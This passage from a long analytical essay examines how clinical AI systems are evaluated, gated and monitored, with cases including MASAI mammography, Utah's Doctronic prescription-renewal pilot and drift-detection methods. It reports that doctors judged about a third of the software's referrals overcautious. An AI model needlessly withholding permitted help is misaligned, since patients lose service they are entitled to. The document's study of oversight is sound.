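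When a clinic takes a photograph that nobody can grade, the patient still needs an answer. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that the clinics could not always produce images good enough for the software. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. The trade magazine Retinal Physician reports rejection rates of 8% to 39%.

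Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The software ran on remote computers, so a slow internet connection delayed everyone. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

The system still correctly read most of the images it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports its accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. It detected sight-threatening retinopathy with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The most comparable figures from the stored images are 93.6% and 98.2%, so the system kept most of its accuracy in live use. Retina specialists who read the same images had a lower sensitivity, 84.8%,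 and about the same specificity. They checked every image as a safety measure, so the study measured the software's own errors but not what would happen without the check.

Software that accepts nearly every image is not necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* covers an Indian system that graded 99.5% of eyes, so a clinic that looked only at rejection rates would have preferred it to Google's. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, but the software recognised only 8% of those as unusable. It also caught only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

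### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial can compare what happens to patients, whereas an accuracy study compares a system's output with the right answer. The largest example here is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned how radiologists would read each woman's mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for 105,934 women.

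In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
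| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also puts the reduction in reading workload at 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This outcome is hard to measure from stored images. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran software on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Such a study can show whether the software marked the place where a cancer later appeared, but not whether a radiologist who saw the mark would have recalled the woman.

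### How the non-inferiority test works

The trial's planners did not need AI to reduce interval cancers. Because it saves work, they asked whether it was worse than two radiologists by more than a fixed margin, which is called a non-inferiority test. Let R be the interval-cancer rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The margin was 20%, so the test had three steps:

1. Estimate R from the trial, which gave 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88.
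2. Calculate its 95% confidence interval, which ran from 0.65 to 1.18.
3. Declare AI non-inferior if the upper end is below 1.20.

AI passed narrowly. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and an increase of up to 18% remains possible. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, that would be about 32 additional interval cancers, and the margin would allow 35. Statistics alone cannot settle whether such an increase is acceptable in return for 44% less reading, which is a judgement about premise 4. A trial with a stricter margin of 10% would need nearly four times as many women if the two methods are equally good.

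The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some might never have caused harm. The European panel favours the first explanation because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence.

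### Which authority does MASAI support?

The software in MASAI decided by itself whether a second radiologist would read an examination. At least one radiologist still read every examination and could recall a woman whatever score the software gave her. The trial therefore supports letting software assign the second reading in a similar programme. AJMC (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. The results are not evidence for letting software clear mammograms that no radiologist has seen.

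Past data suggest that the software would miss many cancers if it cleared every examination with a score below 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software version used in MASAI on old examinations and found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10. If nobody had read the examinations with lower scores, about one in eight of those cancers would have been missed. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of them, so about one in fifteen would have been missed. A hospital could let the software clear only examinations with the very lowest scores, which would miss fewer cancers but save less work.

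Evidence from live use is more limited. The British skin-cancer pathway, in which software discharged patients unattended, had no randomised comparison group. The British chest X-ray study was a silent trial, so no patient was discharged because of the software's output. To test unattended clearing of mammograms, researchers could randomly assign low-scoring examinations to be read by one radiologist or by none, then compare the rates of interval cancer in the two groups.

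### Are trial results out of date when they appear?

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. By then, version 2.1 of the software had succeeded version 1.7, which the trial tested. Critics can fairly say that such a trial is slow, tests one version in a few places, and may describe a product no longer on sale.

The delay came mainly from waiting for interval cancers, which can take two years to appear. The trial ran inside an existing screening programme and enrolled its participants in 20 months. Interim results can come sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?* states that after 80,033 women, MASAI's researchers could report that detection had not declined. They could not yet report on interval cancers.

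In an adaptive trial, researchers use early results to change the trial under rules fixed in advance. They might stop early, drop a threshold that performs badly, or recruit more patients than planned. They have to correct for looking at the data repeatedly, because with five evenly spaced looks, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Partway through the IDx-DR trial, the researchers began to seek out patients with high blood sugar under a planned rule. The statistician who triggered the change could not see the software's results, so those results could not influence the decision.

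An update doesn't always require a new trial. Suppose researchers run the old and new versions on the same stored images, and the yes-or-no answers differ in a share d of cases. Then

|r(new) − r(old)| ≤ d

because the two versions are either both right or both wrong in all the other cases. If the old version's error rate was 2% and the two differ on 100 of 20,000 images, the new error rate must be between 1.5% and 2.5%. Experts need to check only those 100 images to find out where in this range it lies. If the new version is right about 60 of them, its error rate is 1.9%.

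This calculation covers only images like the stored ones and only the software's own errors. If an update changes which photographs the software rejects, staff will have to retake different ones, and a short live test should check how well they manage. An update that gives the software more authority, such as clearing images on its own, needs a new trial of that authority. Regulators can also approve a plan for later changes.

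Some findings from a prospective trial still apply after the model is updated. Poor lighting and slow connections in Thai clinics, for example, would also hamper a newer model unless its developers had designed it to work under those conditions.

A stepped introduction better addresses the problem of testing in only a few places. Suppose four hospitals begin without a system, and every three months one of them, chosen at random, starts using it. After six months, two hospitals have it and two do not, so researchers can compare them in the same season and also compare each with its own past. With only a before-and-after comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of a mild winter for a benefit of the system. However, staff at different hospitals may adopt the system differently, so four hospitals give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies.

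### What trial reports should contain

A hospital can judge whether a trial applies to it only if the report describes the system and its use in enough detail. Two reporting standards list what to include. DECIDE-AI, which Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers small, early studies in live care. Researchers following it should describe the users and their training, how the system fitted into the work, any changes to it during the study, and any errors or malfunctions. They should also report how often users agreed with the output and how users' performance changed with practice, as the German medical student's did.

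CONSORT-AI, by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues (2020), adds 14 items to the general standard for reporting randomised trials. Researchers have to name the software version and explain how they obtained and selected the input data and handled missing or poor-quality data. They also have to describe the skills users needed and how the output contributed to decisions, and either analyse the system's errors or explain why they did not. Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy, so a study can meet every requirement and still show that the system should not be used.

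## How can authority be raised in stages?

After a successful trial, an organisation still has to decide how quickly to withdraw the people who check each case. The usual plan has four stages. The system first runs silently, then proposes actions that a person must approve, then acts without waiting for approval while a person reviews every action afterwards, and finally acts while people audit only a sample.

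| Stage | Evidence it yields | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system's own error rate on live cases, if someone else establishes the right answers | Nobody learns how staff or patients respond to the output |
| Review before every action | How often reviewers change a proposal, and whether the process works with real users | Reviewers may approve out of habit, which lets errors through and makes the system look accurate |
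| Review after every action | What happens when decisions take effect at once | An error may do harm before the reviewer finds it |
| Sampled audit | An estimate of the error rate over months or years, at low cost | Nobody sees most of the errors |

A small audit can easily miss rare but serious errors. If auditors read a random share f of all cases and the system makes k serious errors in a month, the chance that they see at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If they read 5% of cases and the system makes five serious errors, the chance is only 23%.

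The size of each stage should depend on the evidence from the one before. By the rule of three, n cases without an error put the error rate below about 3/n, so the next m cases could still contain up to 3m/n errors on average. That means up to three errors if the next batch is as large as the one before, and up to twelve if it is four times as large. An organisation can therefore limit the harm by making each batch no larger than all the earlier ones together.

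### What a gate should fix in advance

A gate is a condition, fixed in advance, that the evidence must meet before the system gets more authority. In the invented example below, software that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs must pass a gate before it may send renewals to pharmacies without a doctor seeing them first.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 1,000 proposed renewals, each for a different patient |
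| Errors by severity | Serious: could put the patient in hospital. Moderate: the patient needs a change of treatment. Minor: no effect on treatment |
| Pass mark | No serious errors and at most ten moderate ones |
| Subgroup minimums | At least 300 patients over 75 and 300 with kidney disease |
| Stopping rule | The first serious error or the eleventh moderate one ends the attempt, and the count restarts after a repair |
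| Judge | Doctors whom the company does not pay, who see the full medical record but not the software's proposal |
| Going back | A serious error found later, an untested software version or the loss of access to pharmacy records brings back review before every renewal |

A system that passes has a serious-error rate below 0.3% overall and below 1% in each subgroup, with 95% confidence in each figure. Its moderate-error rate is below 1.7%. If the gate allowed ten errors of any kind, a system could pass with ten serious ones.

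This gate also rejects some good systems. A system that makes a serious error in 1 of 1,000 renewals would pass only 37% of the time, and one that makes a serious error in 1 of 10,000 would pass 90% of the time. A company that fails by a single error has a strong motive to argue that the error wasn't serious. Everyone therefore has to agree on what counts as a serious error, and on the judge, before seeing any results.

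### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

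The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages for prescription renewals. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in it.

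Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the 250-prescription threshold applies to the whole pilot or to each group of medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the whole pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions. Under an amendment, each group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and the office still has to approve the move. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported 250 per class as early as January 2026, so the parties may have intended the stricter rule from the start.

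The stricter rule is a large improvement. The agreement sorts about 190 medicines into at least nine classes, so a total of 250 renewals would have averaged about 28 per class. Completing 28 renewals of blood thinners without an error would show only that the error rate for that class is below about 10%.

A group can still include a medicine that is more dangerous than the others. The original list put flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them, in the same class as common statins and blood-pressure tablets. Good results with those safer medicines would have counted towards letting the software renew flecainide too. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

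The agreement counts patients, while the office's current rule counts prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Renewals for the same patient are not independent cases, so 250 prescriptions may provide much less evidence than 250 patients.

### The results so far

In May 2026, the state published data from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

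A second doctor then reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information. Counting renewals that either doctor approved raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. Because the second doctor didn't review the cases the first had approved, this step could only raise the rate. If a second doctor had also reviewed those cases and objected to one in twenty, both doctors would have agreed with the software in only about 86% of all cases.

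*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises later figures from a report of 22 October 2026 by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both doctors disagreed with the AI on each one.

If those 13 were among the completed renewals, the rate of double disagreement is more than 2%, roughly in line with the 3% left over from the five-month data. At that rate, the 1,000 renewals of the second phase would include about 22 that two doctors would have questioned, and these would reach the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them. Not all would cause harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported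 that no disagreement so far had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the software, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The 2,317 requests led to fewer than 600 completed renewals. If the software had recommended renewal for 72% of all requests, it would have made almost 1,700 recommendations. Many requests probably ended before the software made a recommendation, for example because a patient gave up or failed an identity check, and the agreement rates don't include those patients.

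Seven months after launch, the latest point for which its stage is known, the pilot was still in its first phase. In early July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But with fewer than 600 renewals completed by September, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 renewals each. At that pace, nine groups would need almost three years to do so, even if patients spread their requests evenly. A pilot can last at most three years, including extensions. The original twelve-month term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it.

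### Laboratory results that the software may not see

Some of the medicines on the list are safe only with regular blood tests. Spironolactone, for instance, can raise potassium to a dangerous level, and a patient may notice nothing until their heartbeat becomes irregular. The agreement requires the software to ask about "completion of appropriate surveillance laboratory tests", but a patient who had the test may not know the result.

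A rule that passes patients with high potassium to a doctor is useless if the software never receives the potassium level. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi raised this problem in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Nonalgorithmic reports that they found nothing in the public materials to show that the software has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

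The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the pilot's reliance on incomplete records with emergency and urgent care, where clinicians also prescribe without a complete record. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A doctor in an emergency department can partly make up for the missing history by examining the patient and measuring vital signs, and the treatment is often short. Doctronic's software can't examine its patients, who take their medicines for years.

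This gap also makes the agreement rates weaker evidence, because the reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If 2% of patients had a dangerous potassium level that neither the doctor nor the software had seen, the agreement rate would still be 97%, but the true error rate would be up to two percentage points higher than an estimate based on the disagreements. The doctors who asked for laboratory results may have noticed the test's main weakness, but the second doctor overruled them in most cases.

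To measure the effect without delaying the pilot, the state could ask independent doctors to judge a random sample of renewals using the patients' full records. Their judgments would show how often the missing information matters and for which medicines.

### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and interactions and asks whether the medicine still works. Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads the board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

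The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. The state also receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot. This is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, provided that the doctors review carefully, but it doesn't justify starting the second phase, in which doctors review prescriptions after they have gone out.

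Doctronic's case rests on the harm patients suffer when they run out of medicine. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary-care doctors in at least some areas. Pavelle says 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US happen because patients don't take their medicines, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. The company also argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the software may be more thorough than what it replaces. That may be true, but nobody in the pilot has measured the error rate of ordinary renewals. About three months in, the state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

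Before the pilot, the company compared its software with doctors in 500 urgent-care visits and found that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, because it usually involves a new complaint, whereas the danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the first prescription. A silent trial on real renewal requests would have been better evidence, but the pilot began with review before every action.

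Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis and praises its safeguards, but she also thinks it launched with little evidence of how well the system performed. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her other criticisms, including that there was no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own results. The state has since published the five-month data and started an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

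Mello also points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in for a check-up. A patient who renews a blood-pressure tablet online may miss a visit where the doctor would have found diabetes. This harm can occur even if every renewal is correct, so no agreement rate can detect it. The pilot reduces the risk by limiting how many times a patient can renew a medicine before seeing a clinician.

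Responsibility for mistakes is also disputed. Mello and Jaiswal's team both note that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim or limit its liability. The state replies that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, that the company must carry insurance or insure itself, and that patients keep all their legal remedies. Courts have not yet decided how this works in practice.

### How good are Utah's gates?

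The table below shows how the gate to Doctronic's second phase rates on the elements listed earlier, based on the original agreement and the changes the state has since described.

| Element | Doctronic's gate | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | Fixed, but even a perfect run leaves an error rate of up to 1.2% possible |
| Errors by severity | Reviewers grade disagreements by medical risk | The original agreement sets no limit for any grade |
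| Subgroup minimums | A separate count for each group of medicines | No minimum for older patients or those with kidney disease |
| Stopping rule | The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason | No number of errors triggers this |
| Judge | Doctronic's own doctors, with the volunteers' review added later; the state approves the move | Weak at first, now better |
| Going back | The state can change the terms | No stated condition returns a group to the earlier phase |

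The agreement's most serious weakness is that it names benchmarks such as the "physician concordance rate" without stating what rate is good enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that a clinical pilot must ordinarily reach a numeric agreement rate to advance. A number would help, but a 97% rate doesn't show whether the disagreements in the other 3% of cases were harmless or dangerous. The pass mark should therefore include a separate limit on serious errors, and the judges should see patients' laboratory results.

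### Release criteria and permits for automated cars

Automated driving has similar gates. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. They cover whether the system meets its stated requirements, how well it performs in the intended place and use, whether the company has reduced the known risks, and whether its monitoring can find new ones. A steering committee and a safety board inside Waymo check that the remaining risk stays within targets set in advance.

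Waymo applies these criteria again with every major change, whereas Utah's phases mainly describe a single progression towards less review. A release review can still miss a fault, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. Waymo also decides for itself whether it meets the criteria, so outsiders have to trust both its evidence and its decision.

In California, regulators make some of the decisions about how much authority a self-driving car gets. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (use by the public). A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Each permit corresponds to a degree of authority, and the DMV can withdraw one while leaving a lower one in place.

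In October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but still allowed the company to test with a safety driver. One of Cruise's driverless cars had hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her along the road. Utah's agreement doesn't set out a similar return to a more supervised stage. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. An independent judge therefore needs direct access to the evidence, rather than only what the company chooses to report.

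### Scope creep

Authority that a system earned on easy cases can gradually extend to harder ones, which critics call scope creep. TechTarget quotes Mello's warning that once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the original product received. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that she considers most of the medicines in the Utah pilot low-risk but wants people to watch for scope creep.

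Doctronic has already described several stages for giving its system more authority. Pavelle hopes to add medicines to the list once the system has proved safe, including injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss that the company originally left out for safety. Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, says the company can tune the software to approve more of the requests it now passes to doctors.

Tuning can look like a small adjustment because the list of medicines stays the same. Of every 100 requests in the five-month data, the software recommended renewal in 72 and was overcautious in about nine. If the company tuned it to approve those nine as well, about one in nine of its approvals would be of a kind that it had never approved before. Suppose that its error rate is 1% on the 72 familiar cases and 10% on the nine new ones. The overall rate would be

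(72 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.10) / 81 = 2%

so it would double. The software is also unlikely to pick out exactly those nine, and a looser threshold would probably release some of the 19 requests that doctors thought it was right to pass on. The state's data sheet welcomes overcaution in a new system and says that officials aren't in a hurry to reduce it.

Authority can also be extended from one product to another. In October 2026, Utah, which already let software renew prescriptions, allowed Nolla Health's software to choose and prescribe acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and those for the next 400 within about a week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% each month. Nolla's review stages require fewer cases than Doctronic's,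 although choosing a treatment is harder than renewing one.

The low number of patients, 100, is defensible because the pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Even if the system made no errors in 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, which matters less for an acne cream than for a blood thinner. But 100 patients would be far too few if the company later added acne pills such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

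Utah also corrected some of its earlier mistakes. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Another new pilot, August AI, will renew medicines for stable adults and must screen patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human review. Doctronic's results are not evidence for either product, since each company uses its own software.

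The simplest protection against scope creep is to make every extension pass its own gate, counting only cases of the new kind, but this causes delays. If a company had to start from zero for every medicine, rarely used ones might never leave the first stage, and patients who take them would keep waiting for doctors even if the software was safe.

An organisation can shorten the wait by grouping medicines according to what could go wrong. Drugs that need potassium tests could form one group, whichever disease they treat, because a failure to see the result would affect them all. Test results for identity checks and delivery to the pharmacy would apply to every group. Evidence that the software asks the right questions about a statin would not carry over to an injectable diabetes drug, because the patient may also be injecting it incorrectly.

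## How is a decline detected after authority has been granted, and what should follow?

Once a system has passed its last gate, most of its decisions take effect without anyone checking them. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals normally find mistakes in radiologists' reports through discrepancy audits, which become impossible once radiologists stop reporting the images. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that software has classified as normal. Waiting for staff to report harm is unlikely to be enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

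An organisation can monitor four things, and the most informative usually take longest to arrive.

| What it monitors | Example | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, scanner models, missing test results | None | A change in the right answer for the same input |
| Outputs | The share of X-rays that software clears | None | Extra misses and extra false alarms that cancel out |
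| Labelled errors | Doctors re-read a sample of cleared X-rays | Days | Mistakes that the doctors also make |
| Outcomes | Cancers diagnosed within a year of a clear result | Weeks to years | Harm that treatment prevented, or that nobody recorded |

Even a simple count of outputs can reveal a problem. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email showed that two of them had stopped running. One no longer received images because somebody had changed the description of a type of scan. The other lost its images after a change in the computer system, and the clinic retired it because an alternative was already in use.

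### Changed inputs, unchanged errors

Inputs can change without causing more errors. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the first wave after some delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, barely changed.

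The AUROC was an average over 14 findings, so it could stay steady even if the model got worse at detecting one of them. None of the 14 was COVID-19, so the AUROC also could not show how well the model performed on the new disease. The detector's alarm was therefore a good reason to check the model, but not evidence that it had got worse.

The detector also needed a lot of images. In simulations that increased the share of men, it found no significant change with 500 images, however large the increase. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase of 40%. A small hospital might take months to collect that many.

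Errors can also rise while the inputs stay the same. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. A program that kept the old limit would have started to misclassify everyone whose reading fell between the two limits. No monitor of inputs or outputs could detect this concept shift, because neither had changed. Someone has to compare the program's outputs with diagnoses made under the new limit.

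### How long does an audit take?

Suppose that software makes 1,000 decisions a day, and doctors check a random 2% of them, or 20. The error rate then rises from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 2%. To detect the rise, the doctors need about

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 790

checked cases. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. In 790 cases, the doctors would expect about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so they would raise the alarm at about 13.

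At 20 checks a day, this takes about 40 days. The software makes ten extra errors a day, or 400 in total, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the audit misses the rise. Checking more cases shortens the wait:

| Share checked | Checks per day | Days needed | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 5% | 50 | 16 | 160 |
| 10% | 100 | 8 | 80 |

The doctors can also concentrate their checks on risky cases. Suppose the software is least confident about 200 of its daily decisions, and these include eight of its usual ten errors. If errors double everywhere, the error rate among these 200 rises from 4% to 8%, and about 190 checks are enough to detect the change. If the doctors spend all 20 daily checks on this group, they need ten days. The software makes about 100 extra errors in that time, a quarter as many as with random checks.

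However, this audit would never find a problem confined to the other 800 decisions. Such a problem can arise if a change of scanner makes the software confidently wrong. If the doctors check 15 low-confidence cases and five others each day, they can detect a doubling of errors across all cases in 13 days. If all ten extra errors fall among the other 800, they need about two months. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the doctors must weight each group's error rate by its share of all decisions.

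### Checking every day without constant false alarms

The calculation assumes a single test after 790 cases, but 40 days is too long to wait if the software suddenly fails. Testing more often, however, produces more false alarms. If the doctors test each month's cases separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, even if the software never changes. If they retest the growing total after every case, they are certain to get a false alarm eventually.

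A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Here is a simple version for the same audit:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Double the score after each error, because an error is twice as likely at a rate of 2% as at 1%.
3. Multiply it by 0.98/0.99 after each correct decision.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the error rate is still 1%, the score's expected value stays at 1, since 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the audit runs. If the rate is 2% from the start, the alarm comes after about 850 checks on average, slightly later than with the single test. But if the rate jumps to 10%, the alarm comes after about 55 checks, or three days.

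A long period of good performance makes this test slow. After 100 days at an error rate of 1%, the score would typically be so low that a later rise to 2% would take about 80 extra days to detect. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) control chart avoids this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With these resets, the chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the hospital sets the alarm level based on how often it can tolerate one.

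The simple test also assumes that the hospital knows the old error rate exactly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that allows for uncertainty in that rate. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate in validation and, after each labelled case, a new lower bound on the rate in use. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. This test ignores harmless changes and limits false alarms whatever kind of shift occurs, but it needs correct answers for at least some cases.

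### Monitoring with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the correct answers with a second model that predicts where the first is likely to be wrong. Their method raises an alarm when the share of cases with a high predicted error grows too much. They tested the second model on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, after weakening the main models for some groups. The second model was poor at predicting the exact size of errors, but it picked out 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of the cases it picked were false positives.

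The limit on false alarms holds only if cases with small errors don't start to look risky more often. The method also can't detect a pure concept shift, because the second model uses only the inputs. It would have missed the change in the definition of hypertension.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried label-free monitoring on two commercial chest X-ray products in Britain's National Health Service. They used stored images to simulate live use. For each finding, such as an enlarged aorta, a CUSUM chart tracked whether the software reported it more or less often than expected from patients' age and sex. The team ran 5,000 simulations per finding to set the chart's limits for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

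Over 898 X-rays at one site, the charts signalled a change for four findings. Neither company had updated its software, so the patients or images may have changed. Some signals could also be due to chance, because the team ran many charts without correcting for multiple testing. At the other site, the monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted it. A hospital investigating an incident two months later would face the same problem, so hospitals should decide in advance how long to keep this data.

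A hospital can also combine a small audit with predicted errors for every case. This approach, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the error rate as

average predicted error over all cases + average of (actual − predicted error) over audited cases

Suppose the predicted error rate averages 1.6% over 30,000 decisions. In a random audit of 600 of them, the predicted average is 1.5% and the actual rate is 2.0%. The predictions were 0.5 percentage points too low in the audit, so the corrected estimate is 1.6% + 0.5% = 2.1%. This correction removes the bias in the predictions, and if the predictions are good, the estimate is more precise than one based on the audit alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to continuous monitoring. In an experiment on classifying forests, *Extending Prediction-Powered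 Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that a related method detected excess errors much faster than using labelled cases alone, with few false alarms.

### Four systems tracked with real outcomes

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months, using the outcomes in patients' records as labels. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The calibration slope in the table should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

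| What the system predicts | AUROC in validation | AUROC after six months | Slope in validation | Slope after six months | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

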